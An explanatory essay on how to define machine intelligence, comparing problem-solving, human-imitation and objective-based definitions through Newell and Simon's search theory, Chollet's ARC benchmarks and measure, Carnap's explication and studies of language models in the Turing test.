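# Defining machine intelligence by objectives or by problem solving

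## What a definition of machine intelligence is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build intelligent machines, but its researchers have never settled on one definition of "intelligent". Three definitions have been the most influential. Under the problem-solving definition, intelligence is the ability to find solutions to stated problems. Under the imitation-based definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it behaves or thinks like a human. Under the objective-based definition, which became standard in AI, a machine's intelligence depends on how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives. All three give the same answer for many machines. A strong chess program, for example, finds good moves, plays much as a human master might, and achieves the objective of winning. The definitions lead to different answers when researchers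 have to decide what to build next or how to tell whether it worked.

In August 1955 four researchers gave the field its name when they proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, studying artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The next sentence listed abilities the machines should learn, including how to "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Simulating intelligence and solving problems are different aims, because a machine might solve the problems by methods no person uses, and a faithful simulation of a person would fail at many of them.

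Further down, McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. A sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid is mechanical. They added that trying every possible answer in order would solve any such problem, but inefficiently, so a theory of intelligence would also need some measure of efficiency. Whoever sets a problem of this kind also supplies the test for success, so the question of what the machine should aim for does not arise.

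The founders later defined intelligence in different ways. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a definition influences the research that follows from it, and the founders' later statements support this. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who founded one of the leading research centres, took the scope of human action as their standard, but also asked for behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1985 that intelligence usually means the ability to solve hard problems. John McCarthy moved furthest from simulation. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and answered the question of whether AI is about simulating human intelligence with "Sometimes but not always or even usually." He also conceded that nobody yet had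 a solid definition that made no reference to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent.

### Agents, objectives and utility

McCarthy's word "goals" is one of a few terms that most of the later argument relies on. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies the word to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. The environment is everything the agent perceives and acts on, including how those things respond to the agent's actions. The agent perceives something, acts, changes the environment and perceives the result, in a loop. An agent does not need a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes a language model that moves around the internet, reads and edits files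 and writes its own tools. The environment of such an agent consists of data.

Being an agent does not make a thing intelligent, as the thermostat shows. To judge how well an agent acts, one needs an objective, meaning whatever measures its success. It may be a goal to reach (the exit of a maze), a cost to reduce (fuel burned on the way) or a utility to maximise. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, it needs a way to rate an action that could turn out well or badly. The usual one is expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

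EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

Suppose an agent can take £100 for certain, or toss a fair coin that pays £220 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth 0.5 × £220 = £110 on average, so an agent that maximises expected money will toss. A second agent has a utility function that rates £0 at 0, £100 at 10 and £220 at 16, because the second hundred pounds matters less to it than the first. For this agent the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 16 = 8 and the certain £100 has a utility of 10, so it takes the £100. Neither agent has made a mistake, since they know the same odds, do the same kind of sum and differ only in what they count as good. Russell traces the averaging to the theologian Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century and the notion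 of utility to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth.

Designers can give an agent its objective as a reward, a number it receives at each step, and build or train it to make the total as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step might choose between one marshmallow now and two later. The marshmallow now counts as 1. Two marshmallows three steps away count as 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so the agent waits. Two marshmallows seven steps away count as only about 0.96, so the agent takes the one available now.

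### Choosing a definition

This vocabulary doesn't settle which definition of intelligence is right, and there is a good case that definitions shouldn't be judged as right or wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability" in the middle of the twentieth century. His method, which he called explication, was to replace a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a given purpose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his example of the word "fish", which once included whales in everyday speech. Biologists found it more useful to leave whales out. They had learned facts about whales, but the facts alone did not oblige anyone to draw the line there. On this view, no replacement is the "correct" one, any more than there is a correct choice of language, and several can coexist for different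 purposes.

A choice of this kind can still be good or bad. Carnap proposed four tests for judging it. Following Wang, Chen (2026) uses them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* to compare definitions that might cover both people and machines.

Similarity, the first requirement, means that the new concept should serve in most of the cases where people used the old one, though it may differ from it considerably. Intelligence defined as the time needed to run 100 metres would be easy to measure but would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Exactness requires explicit rules for using the new concept. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary on this point because it explains intelligence in terms of the ability to "understand and learn well", and "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence".

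A new concept is fruitful if it helps researchers state general laws and make predictions. Carnap observed that science often moves from a yes-or-no concept ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer") and then to a number (25 degrees), and temperature turned out to appear in many laws. But a numerical concept isn't always fruitful. Carnap also recalled psychologists who had defined quantities by exact descriptions of tests, found no laws connecting them with anything else, and dropped them. That warning applies with some force to machine intelligence, where researchers favor benchmark scores. Carnap treated simplicity as secondary, a way to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

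The tests can conflict. Defining intelligence as speed at solving a thousand equations would be exact and simple, but it would be a poor definition because it is so far from how people ordinarily use the word.

Peter Strawson, another philosopher, had a more basic complaint, that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem people had with it. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the looseness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. That answer is probably enough for an engineer who needs to know what to build, but it will not satisfy a person who wants to know whether a machine really thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that the field's standard formulations leave open whether actions that indicate intelligence in humans also indicate it in machines.

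Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, which for AI is little more than "what AI researchers have been doing". A journal editor can use such a definition to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal. A working definition prescribes how to use the word. It sets the objective of a research project and so determines which features of human intelligence the project must reproduce and which it can ignore. In Wang's view, even researchers who think the debate is a waste of time have a working definition, which their choice of goals and tests reveals.

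### Six candidates and two winners

Chen applies Carnap's tests to six working definitions. The table gives what Chen considers the main point in favour of each and the main objection to it.

| Intelligence as | In its favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Testable, with a long record in human psychology | Leaves out infants and animals; a program built for the test may do little else well |
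| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no exact meaning and varies with the solver |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and productive in reinforcement learning | Offers no common scale for a person's rewards and a machine's |
| Adapting to environments | Among the closest to agreement between experts | So broad that it lets in bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Directs attention to how a system is built rather than how much data it has | Children learn faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
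| Predicting | Easy to check, for people and machines alike | A weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent |

There is less agreement behind the fourth row than it seems. In a survey Chen cites, 56 per cent of researchers and engineers endorsed Wang's definition, the most popular of the nine.

Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Chen objects that the reward definition overrates greedy agents, which take the most they can get at every stage, like a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. That is true of a test that scores each step separately, but reinforcement learning scores the discounted sum of rewards, so the greedy agent does worse whenever waiting would bring a larger total. Chen also considers scoring only the final result, but objects that an observer could not then tell foresight from luck. This objection is stronger, but it concerns how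 to test for intelligence more than what intelligence is. The objective-based definition rates an action by its expected result, so a bad choice that happens to turn out well still rates poorly.

Chen is not satisfied with any of the six definitions and proposes a seventh, in which intelligence requires both predicting accurately and benefiting from the prediction. The second requirement is meant to exclude weather forecasts and to explain why a person who foresees rain and takes an umbrella seems cleverer than one who foresees it and gets wet. It also brings objectives back into the definition, because Chen holds that an agent can benefit from a prediction only if it can think of possible actions and assign a value to the state it is in. Economists and AI researchers call such an assignment of values to states a utility function.

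Wang had applied the same four tests seven years earlier and reached a different definition, that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This is a version of the adaptation view that Chen rejects as too broad. Careful researchers can use the same criteria and still disagree because the criteria have no fixed weights. Wang says that researchers set the weights subjectively and that the final choice is a compromise. Carnap's tests can expose a bad definition and make a disagreement easier to locate, but they can't determine which definition is best.

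The choice of definition affects which actual machines people call intelligent. Chen concludes that the AI agents now widely used in business are not intelligent, partly because nothing in them corresponds to a benefit of their own. In the same month, Ma and Narayanan published a definition that requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They acknowledge that the meaning of intelligence is disputed and that they are choosing one. Under their definition, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, as long as it achieves its goals effectively. An experiment could show how well such an algorithm achieves its goals, but not whether intelligence requires the algorithm to gain anything by doing so.

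### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used AI textbook, sort definitions into four groups using two questions. The first is whether the definition concerns the system's thinking or its behavior. The second is whether it measures success against human performance or against an ideal standard they call rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

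| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Build a program from a theory of the human mind and compare its steps with people's | Derive correct conclusions from premises by the rules of logic |
| **Acting** | Behave so that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person, as in the Turing test | Act so as to get the best expected outcome |

The distinction between thinking and acting matters more than it may seem. Someone who pulls their hand back from a hot stove acts rationally without reasoning, and would do worse by stopping to reason. A system could also draw every correct conclusion from what it knows and still do nothing.

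The imitation-based definition fills the left-hand column, since some people who hold it care about human thought and others about human behaviour. The objective-based definition sits in the bottom right-hand cell. It gives rise to what Russell calls the standard model, in which people build a machine to optimise a fixed objective they give it.

The problem-solving definition doesn't correspond to any single cell. A program that proves theorems by logic belongs at the top right. A program that searches for the cheapest route to a destination fits better at the bottom right, because it has a cost to minimise and its output is a series of actions. Newell and Simon wanted their General Problem Solver to solve problems correctly, but they cared more about whether the order and timing of its steps matched those of people working on the same problems, so it belongs at least partly at the top left.

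Wang uses a different scheme, which gives problem solving its own place. It describes an agent by the sequences of its percepts (the things it perceives), internal states and actions. A definition based on problem-solving capability matches one percept (the problem) with one action (the solution) at a single moment. A definition based on rationality concerns the function that maps the agent's whole history of percepts to its whole history of actions, across every kind of situation it meets.

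## Intelligence as solving problems

In Wang's scheme, problem solving is one percept (the question) followed by one action (the answer). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who did as much as anyone to develop the view of intelligence as problem solving, were interested in what happens in between. They used their 1975 Turing Award lecture to explain how a machine can find an answer it does not already have. In the lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they started from the common opinion that the ability to solve problems is a prime sign of intelligence, and then asked what a problem is.

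### Tests, generators and search

Newell and Simon took up a question from one of Plato's dialogues, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Plato's answer was that people remember it from an earlier existence. Newell and Simon's simpler answer was that people can often recognise a solution without being able to produce one. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test that solutions must pass and a generator, a process that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test.

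In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can generate legal moves and test for checkmate. But no person or machine has a way to generate only winning moves, so players have to generate possible moves and evaluate them, often wrongly.

A generator needs what Newell and Simon called a problem space, which contains every situation that could come up while working on the problem, including the starting situation and the goal. In chess these situations are board positions, and a move turns one position into another. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that a symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one of them is a solution. A symbol system is a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, such as a computer or, they believed, a human mind. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for trying the promising candidates early. Newell and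 Simon offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of writing programs, without deriving it from anything more basic, and compared it to the biologists' doctrine that living things consist of cells.

Search of this kind works only if the problem space has some order. If solutions were scattered at random, no solver could do better than any other, except by luck. A bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and even a clever thief may need to try them all if the lock is well made. But if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief who notices the clicks needs at most 30 tries. On this view, intelligence is the ability to find such information in a problem and use it.

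### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's own example was the equation ax + b = cx + d. With numbers in place of the letters, it might be:

5x + 3 = 2x + 12

The test is whether a number makes the two sides equal. A crude generator could try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and here it would succeed on the fourth attempt. If the 12 were 13, the solution would be 10/3, which a generator of whole numbers would never reach.

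A better generator compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, "x = some number", and removes the differences one at a time:

1. There is an unwanted 2x on the right. Subtracting 2x from both sides gives 3x + 3 = 12.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting 3 from both sides gives 3x = 9.
3. The x has an unwanted coefficient of 3. Dividing both sides by 3 gives x = 3.

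The result passes the test, since both sides of the original equation equal 18. Two kinds of information guided the steps. The first is a rule for all equations of this type, that the solver must do the same thing to both sides so that the solution stays the same. The second is the remaining differences between the current equation and the desired form, which change as the solver works. Choosing actions that reduce those differences is called means-ends analysis.

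The General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, was built around this method. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reproduces part of its flow chart, which has three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an operator (an action) to an object. To transform *a* into *b*, the program compares them and sets the goal of reducing a difference it finds. It then picks an operator that affects that kind of difference and sets the goal of applying it. If the operator does not yet fit *a*, the mismatch is a new difference to reduce.

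Suppose someone is outside a locked house and wants to be inside. The current state and the goal differ in location, and walking through the door would remove that difference. Walking through requires an open door, so the next goal is to open it, which requires a key. The key is under a flowerpot, so the first step is to lift the flowerpot. A solver that looked only for actions resembling the goal would never find this step, because lifting a flowerpot does not resemble being indoors.

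The method works poorly when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while, as when someone has to break up a finished row of a sliding-tile puzzle to complete the next. The program was also "general" only in a limited sense. It used the same method for each problem, but people had to describe the problem's objects and operators and specify which operators affect which differences.

### Choosing what to do next

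The algebra problem is unusual because each step leads to just one sensible next step. In most problems the possibilities branch. If every situation leads to B new ones, the search has B to the power D branches after D steps. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million. A player who considers only the three most promising moves each time has 3⁶, or 729, lines to examine when looking six moves ahead. This selectivity only delays the explosion, since the tree still has about 3.5 billion branches at depth 20.

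This growth is why Newell and Simon thought intelligence matters at all. A machine with limited resources can't try everything, so its intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next". They divided this into choosing which of the situations reached so far to continue from and choosing which direction to take from there. Best-first search makes the first choice by continuing from whichever situation seems closest to the goal, and means-ends analysis makes the second.

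So solving a problem with a great deal of search isn't a sign of great intelligence. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred and played better. Newell and Simon attributed much of the difference to knowledge. They estimated that a master can recognise around 50,000 patterns on the board, and a pattern that suggests a good move makes much of the search unnecessary. Designers of expert systems later made commercial use of stored knowledge. Newell and Simon also thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on searching enormous trees, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

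Marvin Minsky's 1985 definition of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems suggests that Deep Blue was intelligent, as long as chess is hard. But it doesn't specify what makes a problem hard, or for whom. In 1968, Minsky had defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans". Deep Blue was a success for AI by that standard too. Newell and Simon defined difficulty without mentioning humans. For them, a problem is one that would take a large amount of search if the solver did not apply enough intelligence. Deep Blue did that search, so under their theory it deserves less credit than the grandmaster it beat, even though it solved the same problem better.

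### Chollet's revision

The writer Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. AI researchers have often complained that this changes the standard after a machine has met it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the critics were partly right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could also be used to learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine whose builders could make it play well without giving it those abilities.

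*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes two ways developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent: building in prior knowledge and supplying more training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the answer into a program, the result shows the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's. Similarly, a lookup table that handles each new situation by copying the response from the most similar one on record could master any video game, given enough recorded situations. It would still have almost no ability to handle situations unlike those.

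Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Counting solved problems would rank it above almost every human player, even though most of those players could have learned another character in an afternoon.

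Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. A "system" here is whatever does the learning, and it produces a separate "skill program" for each task. Intelligence is a property of the system, not of the programs, however skilled they are. For example, a neural network's training procedure could be a system, and the finished network that plays one game would be a skill program.

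To turn this into a formula, Chollet used algorithmic complexity, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the formula, S is the shortest program that performs well enough on the task, F is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples alone, and I₀ is the system before training. H(S) is the complexity of S, and H(S | R) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given some other information R. The measure has three main ingredients, each a proportion of H(S).

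Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained from the start:

P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S)

Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training. Here Iₜ is the system at step t, and dₜ is what it sees at that step:

E = Σ [H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples:

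GD = H(S | F, I₀) / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty, the least intuitive of these, is high when the simplest rule that fits past examples predicts new ones poorly. Chollet gives the example of a learner that sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

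The full measure averages over all the tasks T in some chosen scope:

Intelligence = average over T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over the possible courses of training, C, that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that learns the task only half the time loses credit. Suppose two systems always reach the required skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both, and set ω and θ to 1. One has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. The other has priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.2, and scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A count of solved tasks would call them equal.

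No general procedure can compute algorithmic complexity, so the formula serves as a guide to designing tests rather than as something to calculate. Chollet acknowledges that the choice of tasks and the values ω are subjective, and says that a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people. The theory does not explain the system's own aims. Chollet assumes that the system tries to produce skilled programs, and does not try to model why.

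### The ARC tests

Chollet introduced a test with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the tasks to draw only on knowledge that developmental psychologists think is innate in humans: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The tasks contain no words or arrows, and secret test tasks make it harder to get a good score by using more training data.

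The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained unsolved for several years, but by 2026 AI systems had come close to the maximum score (*PotARCin*, 2026). ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, gives a top score of 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. A year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

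| Test | Task | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | Close to the maximum |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 91.25% in the December 2026 competition results |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its provider's adapter; 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best on the standard set-up; 72.56% for the competition winner |

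Human scores depend heavily on who takes the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private tasks, while 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses an adapter that also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter raised the score of GPT-6.2 Astra by about 30 points, from 70.3 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by nearly 48 points. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do worse. Such gaps make it harder to rank models, but they are less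 of a problem for Chollet's definition, which applies to whole systems.

The best evidence that success on these tests amounts to intelligence in Chollet's sense is how efficiently GPT-6 Astra completed them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is close to Chollet's requirement of a lot of skill from little experience of the task.

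The formula's weak point is its denominator. A headline score is the share of tasks solved, and it leaves out what the system knew beforehand. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with a system built on a language model of 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the same leaderboard. Chollet's measure might favour either one, depending on how much of the larger model's prior learning was relevant to the puzzles, which nobody can calculate. Differences in cost are easier to see. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *PotARCin* raises a separate doubt about whether a system that produces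 the right grid has learned a rule it could reuse on closely related tasks.

The systems that do well on ARC support much of what Newell and Simon said in 1976. In Frieder's system, independent agents write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another component inspects and revises the results. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents test guesses about a game's rules and record those they have ruled out. These systems generate and test possible solutions, as Newell and Simon described, but use neural networks that are far better generators than any the two had. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural networks and searches for short rules that reproduce the grids. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.000035 per task. Search without learned knowledge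 can therefore solve some tasks cheaply, but it scores far below the leading systems.

### A problem with an exact test

The problem-solving definition looks strongest today in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. According to the company's timetable, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), AI agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and translating it for the proof checker Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

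The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The problem is, roughly, whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever, or whether it can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed at some point. The official statement defines what counts as a solution, and a proof of either answer would be enough.

This fits Newell and Simon's account almost exactly. The candidates are proofs, the generator is an AI model, and the test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the stated theorem, which it does only if every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Neither the agents nor the people who launched them needed to judge whether solving the problem makes the world better off. People who disagree about politics, or about what AI is for, can agree that the problem is solved. An objective-based definition can describe the same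 event, with a valid proof as the objective, but it's hard to see what that description adds.

Chollet's objection is harder to dismiss here. Although no published solution existed for the model to copy, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on the problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. By his account, the company replied that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer the question about training. Lean can certify the proof either way, but the answer would affect Chollet's measure, because anything the model had learned from the drafts would count as prior knowledge.

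### Who states the problem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to decide which statement is worth proving and whether the formal version matches what they meant. They may also want more than a correct proof. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution. Many of them had presumably hoped that whoever solved the problem would learn something about fluids on the way, but the problem as stated required only a correct answer.

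According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC competition made a similar distinction when they said that leading AI systems could now work through open problems "once they are formalised". The problem-solving definition assumes that a vague difficulty has already been turned into a problem with a test. Newell and Simon recognised this, writing that how a system constructs a suitable problem space for a real situation was still a frontier question.

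Newell and Simon replied that formulating a problem may itself be a kind of search. In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program could try every arrangement, but that would take far too long. Or it could use the colours of the squares. The missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so no arrangement works. Newell and Simon suggested that the program is still searching in this case, but through possible ways to represent the problem rather than through possible solutions. They would have rated any system that found the colouring argument by itself as highly intelligent.

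ARC-AGI-3 makes the reply more convincing than it was in 1976. Its games reward what ARC Prize calls the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", and the best systems can now complete the games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas as well as known ones.

In both examples, though, somebody had already decided what counted as success. The colouring argument is a better representation because it settles the question about the dominoes, and the designers of each ARC-AGI-3 game decided what completes a level before any agent began to play. Outside puzzles and games, people often disagree about what counts as success. A city government that wants better transport might mean shorter journeys, fewer deaths or cleaner air, and each goal makes a different problem with a different test. A defender of the problem-solving definition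 can answer that choosing between them is one more problem, solved by finding the test that most residents would accept. But someone still has to decide that residents' approval is the right test, and searching for solutions within the problem cannot settle that.

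## Intelligence as resembling humans

Under the imitation-based definition, a machine is intelligent if it behaves or thinks as an intelligent person would. People provide the standard, so nobody has to define success separately. The best argument for this view is that it judges machines by the same evidence people accept from each other. People cannot inspect each other's thoughts, so they judge each other's intelligence by words and actions. Anyone who refuses to judge a machine the same way needs to explain why.

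### The imitation game

Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

In Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's hairstyle as his own, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine.

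Typing hides voices and appearances, which Turing thought irrelevant to the intellect, and it lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

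The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person. To avoid endless argument, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already play a version of the game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have only memorised it. He imagined asking a machine why its sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers.

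Turing was more cautious about what failing the game shows. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and called it "a very strong one". He answered that the objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. So although passing is evidence of intelligence, a failure may show only that the machine is unlike a person. That makes the game better as a test than as a definition, because a definition also has to identify what isn't intelligent.

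Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. People often treat these numbers as the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that they are only part of his prediction.

### Language models and the Turing test

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which should make them good at this game whether or not they acquire human goals. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. An interrogator who guessed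 at random would choose the machine as the human half the time.

The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

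| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. ELIZA's low score matters because a machine could also reach 50 per cent if interrogators weren't paying attention. The results also suggest that Turing's prediction set a low bar. Both newer models fooled interrogators more than 30 per cent of the time even with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA came close to that rate among the Prolific participants.

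The experiment shows that by early 2025 a language model could take a stranger's place in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing, and one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not measure intelligence directly. They add that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the interrogator. This is a fair defence of the test as a measure of humanlikeness, but GPT-4.5's score doubled when it adopted the persona of a teenager who doesn't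 know much, which did not make the model more intelligent.

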